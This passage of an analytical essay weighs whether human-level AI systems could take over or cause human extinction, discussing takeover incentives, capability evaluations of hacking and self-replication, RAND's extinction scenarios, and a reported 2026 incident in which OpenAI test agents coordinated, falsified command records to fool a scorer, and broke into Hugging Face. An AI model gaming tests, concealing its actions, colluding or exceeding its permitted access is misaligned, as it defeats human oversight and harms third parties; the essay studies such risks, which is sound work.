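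Karnofsky thinks restricting the number of copies would not remove the danger. If people kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could rent or steal computing power and copy itself. This is in one respect the more worrying of his two scenarios, because it doesn't require millions of systems to conspire from the start. But a single human-level system would have to outwit security staff with AI systems of their own many times without being caught.

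### Would the copies act together?

Copies of one model have the same parameters, so they share whatever tendencies training gave them. A million copies might therefore trust each other much more easily than a million strangers would. But copies with the same character can still have different aims. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, each may try to get the better deal for its own side.

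Systems from different makers have even less reason to cooperate. Karnofsky suggests that they could email each other, but doesn't explain in detail how they would coordinate. A commenter expected companies to oversee their AI systems effectively, largely by using other AI, which would make a worldwide alliance of the systems unlikely. Karnofsky replied that there was no consensus that such powerful techniques would exist, and that the question was outside the scope of his essay. The commenter then argued that an alliance was unlikely even without those techniques. If AI systems emailed each other, a human overseer could pretend to be one of them and ask about the plan. More generally, whatever helped AI systems trust each other would also help people oversee them, so conspiracy was unlikely to be easy while oversight remained difficult. In reply to a different reader, Karnofsky said he would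 be extremely nervous if safety depended on AI systems failing to cooperate when each of them wanted to defeat humanity. That is a good reason to want other safeguards, but it doesn't show that the systems would be likely to cooperate.

Large numbers also make a secret harder to keep. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away in a year, 317 million copies would give it away about 300 times. But the copies would not be independent. If one copy revealed the plan when asked a certain question, the others probably would too, while a model that hid its intentions well might hide them in every copy. Experiments with present-day agents can show whether copies cooperate without instructions, but inferring a worldwide conspiracy from their results would be a large extrapolation.

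One objection is that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, as rival states do. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power is no help if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and work together, because then only the total resources on each side matter. That's true, but he assumes that the rivals would work together, which is the point in dispute.

Amodei's better answer is that companies train their systems in similar ways, so the same fault may appear in all of them at once, and that the cost of training may leave the world with only a handful of underlying models. He adds that even a small fraction of hostile systems could do great damage if the available technology favoured attackers over defenders.

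Correlated faults would weaken the defence, since a company could not rely on a second AI system to report the first if both had learned to deceive their overseers. But systems with the same fault don't necessarily become allies. Two dishonest employees, for example, may steal from each other as readily as from their employer. Amodei's point about attackers works without any alliance, but it also makes force of numbers unnecessary, because if a few systems could win with a sufficiently destructive weapon, the danger would come from the weapon.

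### When would an attempt make sense?

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would want to defeat humanity. Many arguments for AI risk explain this motive by "instrumental convergence", the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all seek it. Carlsmith relied on this idea in the report that introduced APS systems. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he asks more carefully what would have to be true for an AI system to rationally choose a takeover.

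Some of his conditions concern the system's ability to act as an agent. An APS system can plan, but its behaviour in the case at hand must actually come from planning, and it must stick to a plan long enough to finish it, which people often fail to do. Its search for plans must also include takeover, an option that people with ordinary goals don't normally consider.

Other conditions concern the system's goals. They must include some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to happen and help achieve that outcome. If the system's only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes, a takeover that lasts months would not help.

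Finally, its best plan for taking over must look better to it than the best alternative that leaves humans in charge. Carlsmith names five factors in this comparison, which can be written as an inequality:

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the system's estimate of its chance of success, A is the value it places on the world after a successful takeover, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. F is how bad failure would be for it, and B is the value of the best peaceful alternative. The notation is a simplification, since Carlsmith assumes only that the system weighs these things in roughly this way.

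Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, failure −20 and cooperation 40, and the system has no inhibitions. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50%. If it also dislikes deception and violence enough to take 30 off the value of success, the threshold rises to about 67%. A superintelligence with a 99% chance of success and no inhibitions would go ahead even if cooperation were worth 98. Carlsmith therefore thinks the classic argument depends heavily on takeover being very easy, because even a slight preference for power is enough when success is nearly certain. An overwhelmingly powerful system might also find a route that avoided its inhibitions, whereas a weaker system with only one or two routes might find that its inhibitions blocked them.

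A human-level population would probably be in the harder position. It would also have to share the winnings, so the more allies a takeover needed, the less each would gain. If four groups of AI systems with different goals had to cooperate, each might get a quarter of the world. If each group valued the whole world at 100 and a quarter of it at 25, cooperating with people, at 40, would be better even if victory were certain.

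The AI researcher Matthew Barnett takes the point further in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He argues that an AI system might get more of what it wants through trade, law and compromise than through violence, even if violence would succeed. He observes that he doesn't fully share the values of most people on Earth, yet the rest of humanity has not violently disempowered him. His example is less reassuring given the long history of conquest, which shows that people do sometimes disempower a weaker group when they have the chance.

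The same inequality can also favor conflict. If a system expects its developers to delete or retrain it next month, it may place almost no value on cooperation, and failure may leave it no worse off. If B and F are both zero, any chance of success is worth taking. Another commenter thought AI systems would see almost no value in the peaceful alternatives, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. Carlsmith is more hopeful and suggests that people could deliberately make cooperation more attractive to AI systems. How well that would work depends on the systems' goals, which nobody can yet reliably determine.

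He concedes that he knows of no "very clean argument" for expecting dangerous power-seeking from systems that can't take over easily. Instead, he lists difficulties that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier.

Whether people would get a warning also depends on these incentives. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, where people go from obedience to open revolt very quickly once they see a chance of winning. A patient system would wait until its odds improved. But waiting is risky, because developers keep training new systems, and any of them might become a rival or expose the plan. Systems with poor judgement or little to lose would also tend to attack too early. People would therefore probably see failed attempts before a successful one, though they might treat each failure as a fault to repair and carry on.

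### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung reaches a much stronger conclusion in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). He argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and that extinction is the most likely form this would take. His premises are:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
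2. If humanity can build such AI, someone will.
3. If people build such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If capable, misaligned AI tries to disempower humanity by 2100, it will succeed by then.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Dung invites readers to assign probabilities to the premises. If someone gives each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and treats the fifth as certain, the conclusion has a probability of about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. Both figures are lower bounds, because humanity could also lose power in ways the argument leaves out, for example if somebody built an AI system to attack humanity.

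Dung doesn't think AI systems would need superintelligence to defeat humanity. He expects that many systems with little more than Carlsmith's "advanced capability" would be able to do it. He argues that humans came to dominate other mammals through superior mental abilities, and that AI systems would have the further advantages of speed, tireless work, rapid copying and almost instant communication.

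The comparison with mammals is weak support for the claim that human-level systems could defeat humanity. Humans are better than chimpanzees at nearly everything that matters for controlling the planet, whereas a human-level system would face opponents who were as intelligent as it was, were already armed, and owned its hardware. Any advantage it had would have to come almost entirely from copying and speed.

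Much also depends on the word "capable", by which Dung means that an AI system would succeed if it tried. This makes the fifth premise nearly true by definition, and it supports the fourth, since an attempt that is certain to succeed carries little risk. But it also makes the first premise very demanding, because for a population of human-level copies the premise becomes the claim that they would win, which Karnofsky's argument was supposed to establish. If "capable" means only having a fair chance of success, the first premise is easier to accept, but the fourth is harder to defend because of Carlsmith's inequality. A reader who switches between these definitions without noticing may find each premise plausible.

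The number of developers creates a similar tension. Dung supports the third premise by pointing out that many companies and states may eventually build such systems, and all of them would have to get alignment right. But if many groups build them, a misaligned system will also have many rivals, some of which may be on humanity's side. Dung considers this possibility but thinks it rests on too many optimistic assumptions, including that the first developer is responsible and that its system can stop everyone else's. If no system had a large lead, however, the defenders might only need to make each attack unlikely to succeed, rather than stop every dangerous project.

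Dung suspects that training tends to produce systems that pursue a fixed set of final goals, though he allows that their motives could be messier. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers have found the messier kind, with models picking up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He rejects the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, but he still worries that a system might become destructive for some other reason, such as a paranoid personality or a strange moral conclusion. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in the view that the problem is real but manageable, though that interest doesn't obviously explain his warnings.

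In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire substantial power. He concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment remains speculative.

### Control that people hand over

All of this assumes that AI systems would have to fight for their position. Barnett acknowledges that his objection doesn't cover a lawful, peaceful transfer of control, which is the subject of *Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The essay gives one author's views and is mainly about superintelligence, but much of its reasoning applies to less capable systems.

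One argument is that people will willingly put AI in charge of important systems because it works. Early safety researchers debated how strictly developers would isolate a dangerous model, but developers instead connected their models to the internet and let them run code, often with little supervision. In 2016, Google used AI to cut the energy it used to cool its servers by 40%. Once people get used to a saving like that, they don't want to give it up. If AI let a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, going back would mean letting another 100 patients die each week.

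If this is right, the AI systems don't need Karnofsky's secret headquarters, because they can stay in full view on their owners' servers and people will be reluctant to switch them off.

The author also thinks competition discourages supervision. He imagines two investment firms with equally good trading systems. One checks every recommendation, while the other follows them blindly and makes far more trades and far more money. But blind trust has also led to large losses in real markets. In August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes because of faulty trading software, and a competitor soon took it over. Firms therefore have a reason to guard against sudden, expensive errors, but much less reason to guard against a system that makes money for years while it waits for an opportunity.

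The essay's strongest point is that although people could physically shut down the servers to regain control, they probably would not agree to do it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead. A shutdown to stop a hostile AI system might have to last much longer, in many countries at once, on the advice of experts whom half the public distrusted. The 2003 blackout in north-eastern America lasted 29 hours and may have caused as many as 90 deaths.

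This shows that a total shutdown would be very difficult, but people might not need one. According to the same essay, AI is making it cheaper to switch suppliers. A hospital that distrusted one model could then replace it with a competitor's, provided the competitor had enough computers and its model was not part of the same plot. The strength of the objection from dependence therefore depends on whether rival systems would coordinate. The objection is most serious if a single model runs most of the economy, and each leading company would like its own model to do so.

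Governments can sometimes act quickly. In spring 2020, many closed schools, borders and large parts of their economies within weeks, at enormous expense, to slow the spread of COVID-19. They acted late and unevenly, and the public argued about it throughout. But they also had daily death counts as evidence that the danger was real, and AI systems waiting for better odds would give them no such evidence.

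## How close do present systems come to what a takeover would need?

In *Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models* (2024), Seth Baum compared the language models of the time with the characteristics that earlier theoretical work suggested a takeover might need. Bostrom's list in *Superintelligence*, for example, includes strategy, hacking, social manipulation, technological research and making money. Baum concluded that the models fell well short, but he recommended watching for changes because experts disagreed about how far the underlying technology could go. Two years later, AI systems are much better at hacking, long technical tasks and working in groups. There is weaker evidence of progress in judgement, physical work and surviving outside their owners' control.

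### Long autonomous work

A takeover by human-level systems would probably require them to work for weeks or months without human help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a related ability with its "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times human experts on most of the tasks, runs each AI agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the experts' time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, rather than how long the agent can run.

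*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and finds that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

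A 16-hour horizon is less impressive than two days of unsupervised work. The 16 hours is how long the task would take someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee would be faster. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. A 50% success rate is also low for any plan with many steps. If a takeover had 20 stages, even a system with an 80% chance of completing each one would complete them all only about 1% of the time.

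Running many copies could partly make up for this, but copies of one model don't fail independently. If they did, a thousand copies would succeed about a dozen times in total, provided nobody responded to the failures. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding copies wouldn't help with the tasks that the model always fails.

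In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) raises a different problem with the measure. He re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but not the growth since models passed 30 minutes.

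In November 2026, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models lagged behind people where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

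In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from records of OpenAI's and Google's internal AI use that AI systems handle far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. Still, a takeover would resemble real work more than a benchmark, since nobody would have written down the steps and the opponents would respond.

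### Breaking into networks

The clearest progress is in hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Its April 2026 paper, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

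The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the original simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the original simulation in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the institute's tests of individual hacking skills also suggest that models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend too.

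These simulations are easier than real attacks because the institute gives the model access to the network at the start, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

### Copying and surviving

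To escape its owner's control, an AI system would have to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best models of 2023 succeeded on under 5% of its self-replication tests, and those of 2025 on over 60%. The tests cover separate parts of the process in simplified environments, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In *RepliBench* (2025), which describes a set of these tests, Black and colleagues found that models could rent cloud computers and copy a model's files out of systems with simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would keep running.

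METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI models could start a "rogue deployment" inside the company that built them, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR concluded that these models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

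The companies could withdraw from this exercise without anyone finding out, and they could remove confidential details. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. Readers therefore have more reason to suspect the report of understating the danger than of exaggerating it.

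### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the fuller account of what the agents were trying to do.

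OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week.

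Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task. OpenAI's automated scorer did not read transcripts, and they could have earned full marks just by submitting that text. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw, so they set out to deceive it.

The agents' search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. One agent found working login details on the internet on 10 July and a way to extract data from the company's servers the next morning. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to controlling machines in several clusters in under 13 hours. This partly answers the institute's question about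 real networks, though a single break-in doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July, when it stopped the evaluation. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the internal research model responsible for most of the activity.

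OpenAI had received warnings. Agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about similar activity, and the staff on call traced it to an evaluation but advised no need to stop. In early July OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. Agents were communicating again within about two days. Staff had treated the earlier incidents as faults to repair before carrying on, and people might respond to early failed takeover attempts in the same way.

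The agents were far from having the secret headquarters Karnofsky describes. OpenAI had started them on its own computers, and the attack faded once most of them stopped running. But on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software store.

### How well the agents worked together

Before July, people could mostly only argue about whether copies of a model would cooperate without being told to. The agents in this incident did so on a large scale. One agent with an unusually large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents divided up the work and passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator.

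To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed agents to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks. Recruiters approached agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. Several agreed, giving up their own chances of passing, and their runs ended early. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

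The coordination was far from perfect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that a human overseer could pose as an AI system and ask about a plan. Signatures would make this harder, but only if the agents checked them.

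These results may not extend to a worldwide conspiracy, for several reasons. OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate with other agents, so its behaviour was not entirely spontaneous. About 95% of the agents ran that model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, so the incident provides no evidence about whether systems from rival companies would work together. The agents also had similar tasks and a common obstacle, which gave them much more reason to help each other than a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would have.

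None of the hundreds of agents that shared the secret tried to tell a human what was happening, and this finding is harder to dismiss. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some agents had no obvious way to report the problem, and others thought it wasn't their job. OpenAI could give future agents an easy way to report problems, but the incident doesn't show whether they would use it.

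### Did they want power?

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in access to the scorer or information about it, and 66 as interested in acquiring shared infrastructure or login details. Many agents therefore sought access and resources as a means to something else, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But this falls well short of Carlsmith's conditions for a rational takeover, one of which is that the AI prefers takeover to every peaceful alternative.

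Their behaviour doesn't suggest such a preference. The chief coordinator was looking for a way to use Hugging Face's systems to replace its test with an easier one, and it seems to have stopped pursuing this when other agents found no connection. An agent that valued control for its own sake would have had good reason to keep the access. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

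The agents can do harm without an ambition to rule. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another carried on, reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The agents also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one falsified entry. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people, though the same technique could have misled a human reader.

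This evidence about motives has serious limits. Wijk and colleagues could not question the internal model. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied. They also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

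### Persuasion and physical work

In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems need people to hold property for them, or at least not to interfere. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on about 77,000 British adults and more than 700 political issues. Short conversations changed people's stated opinions, and some ways of making a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. These results are worrying for elections, but they are weak evidence that AI could recruit accomplices, because people risk nothing by changing a survey answer and may lose a job or go to prison for hiding a server for an AI system.

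In the July incident, agents persuaded other agents to sacrifice their own tasks, but they were more cautious with people. One agent gained access to an email account and considered using it to ask a researcher for data. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea after one objected that this would be social engineering. The exchange is better evidence of the agents' inclinations than of their ability to persuade anyone.

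Physical work is probably the largest remaining gap. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, but most repeat a narrow range of movements in factories that people supply and maintain. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. That is impressive for a robot, but repairing a power station or making chips would be much harder.

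An AI system can get around some of these limits by designing experiments for existing machines to carry out in automated laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for such a laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still had to handle some of the materials. The help AI could give someone making a biological weapon is a separate question, because that person could do the physical work.

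### Is this more than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, whose estimates underlie Karnofsky's calculation, thinks present systems are alarmingly close to what a takeover would need. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. She describes this as a personal view.

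In Cotra's scenario, a takeover starts inside an AI company. AI agents set up a hidden deployment, weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer, more capable models as the company develops them. The company hands over more and more of its work until the agents control it in practice. By then, governments and armed forces may also depend on the company's systems. In late August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

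Cotra's forecast concerns only the hidden deployment, not the other routes to a takeover that one reader listed, including advanced nanotechnology, a sudden robot coup and biological weapons. The reader objected that most of these would not be available within six months. Cotra's route doesn't require robots at the start, because people would keep supplying electricity, chips and repairs. It also doesn't require the agents to build their own successors from scratch. AI already speeds up the development of new models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI that assists its researchers.

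Her figure is still hard to interpret. It reflects how much larger, more ambitious and more cooperative the misbehaviour had become, and she suggests that another jump of this size might lead agents to try very hard to maintain a hidden deployment. To succeed, they would also have to fool people for months, which the agents in July barely tried to do. Cotra replies that they could easily have tried if they had needed to get past human investigators rather than an automated scorer. Even then, they might not have succeeded. A few months before the incident, METR had judged that the companies' internal agents could not yet make a rogue deployment highly robust.

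Her route depends most on the agents' ability to stay hidden. That is hard to measure, because testing whether an agent can hide from people for months would take months, and an agent that succeeded might look the same as one that had never tried. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of rogue deployments in late 2026, which would give some indication of whether her six-month forecast was on course.

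## Could such systems cause human extinction, on their own or in human hands?

Killing most people would not necessarily cause human extinction, because a few thousand survivors might be enough for humanity to recover. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether AI could kill everyone.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains how he and his colleagues tried to refute their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The hypothesis rested on people being too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They worked out how an AI system might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and counted an attempt as successful only if every human died. Like Karnofsky, they ignored whether an AI would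 aim to cause extinction. They reasoned about scenarios rather than running an experiment, so their results depend on which scenarios they chose.

### Three ways to kill everyone

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them, and people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Even if an AI system aimed at the areas with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

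Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from hunger. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. That would still leave almost three billion alive. Larger arsenals would be worse, and a commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the world had more than 70,000 warheads during the Cold War and might build that many again. A commenter on another post, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, agreed that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly, but worried that it might lead countries to release biological weapons while it wrecked the defences against them.

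The RAND team found extinction by disease harder to dismiss. They could not determine whether it was likely, but they could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes their report at length. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors (8 billion × 0.01%). To leave fewer than 4,000, it would have to kill more than 99.99995%. The team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help to spread them quickly. But the diseases would also have to infect isolated communities, and people would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa closed its harbours and had no influenza deaths, while nearby Western Samoa lost about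 a fifth of its population.

The climate scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for humans. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, although they were unsure what AI would contribute.

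An operation of that size would be very hard to hide. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that someone was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. Even spread over ten years, the releases in RAND's scenario would be more than a thousand times as large each year. A plotter could store the gases and release them all at the end, but a leak of 1% of the stored gas would exceed the emissions reported in 2018.

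Vermeer's public summary of the study is that it would be "very hard" for AI to kill everyone. That is fair, but the team set out to show that no scenario was conclusively an extinction threat, and they ended with one possible counterexample and another they couldn't rule out. They also considered attackers who combined several methods, so that each method had fewer people left to kill. Any survivors might then be too few and too disorganised to live through the next natural disaster. The study does support the conclusion that none of the three scenarios would lead to extinction by accident.

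### Does an AI system need superintelligence to do it?

The RAND team concluded that an AI system could not exterminate humanity unless it had four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
3. a way to keep running once nobody is left to maintain it;
4. enough skill at persuading or deceiving people to get their help and stay hidden until it succeeds.

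An AI system does not need intelligence to have the goal of causing human extinction. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent built on an OpenAI model, and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up powerful bombs and posted threats on Twitter. A misaligned system might also adopt such a goal without being told to, and it would not have to be more intelligent than people to do so.

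It is less clear that an AI system needs this objective to cause extinction. The team was probably right that the three methods it examined require it, since producing hundreds of millions of tonnes of a heat-trapping gas would have to be deliberate. But it did not examine the danger behind Critch and Krueger's Human Fragility Argument, in which people die as a side effect of what machines do to the Earth. Such machines would not need this objective, but they would need to keep operating without people, which is the third requirement.

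An AI system could take control of physical equipment by hacking it, or people could give it control. Hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, so ordinary human skill is enough for some attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company's GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. But breaking into a chemical company's network is much easier than running its factories for years against its owners' wishes. A system that already managed the factories with the owners' approval would have a considerable advantage.

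For AI systems, surviving without people depends more on industry than on intelligence. One of Karnofsky's readers pointed out that AI systems that destroyed civilisation would lose their own power stations, and in a pandemic the power would probably fail before the disease reached the last survivors. A superintelligence might be quicker to design robots that could replace human workers, but it would still need factories to build them. Human-level systems could do the same work if they directed millions of capable robots. No such robots exist in those numbers, so surviving without people is currently the requirement that AI systems are furthest from meeting.

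An AI system that didn't care about its own future might not need robots to cause extinction. The Sociable's account of the climate scenario lists only three minimum capabilities: organising chemical production, hiding it, and wanting extinction. It doesn't list survival, and gases that last for centuries would continue to heat the planet after every computer had stopped.

Intelligence probably helps most with deception, but people of ordinary intelligence have hidden very large and deadly projects. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. Western governments learned much of what they knew about its scale from defectors. But a police state protected the programme, and its scientists thought they were defending their country. An AI system with no state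 behind it would have to hide both the work and the fact that the work would kill the people doing it.

None of the four requirements therefore needs a superintelligence. Meeting all four at once would be far harder for a human-level system than meeting any one, especially because people would have years to notice. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally. But he opposes halting AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and that extinction is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, monitor for new diseases and fund AI safety research. Most of these measures would be worth taking even if AI posed no danger.

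### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team had analysed the wrong plan. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, because they only have to make further resistance look pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. An AI system that took control this way could then kill everyone by any method it chose. A commenter defending the argument adds that the system would not need to hurry and could order some people to kill others.

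The German occupation of the Netherlands supports the claim that control makes killing easier. The Dutch surrender enabled the Germans to deport and murder about 100,000 Dutch Jews, roughly three quarters of the country's Jewish population, with the help of Dutch officials and police.

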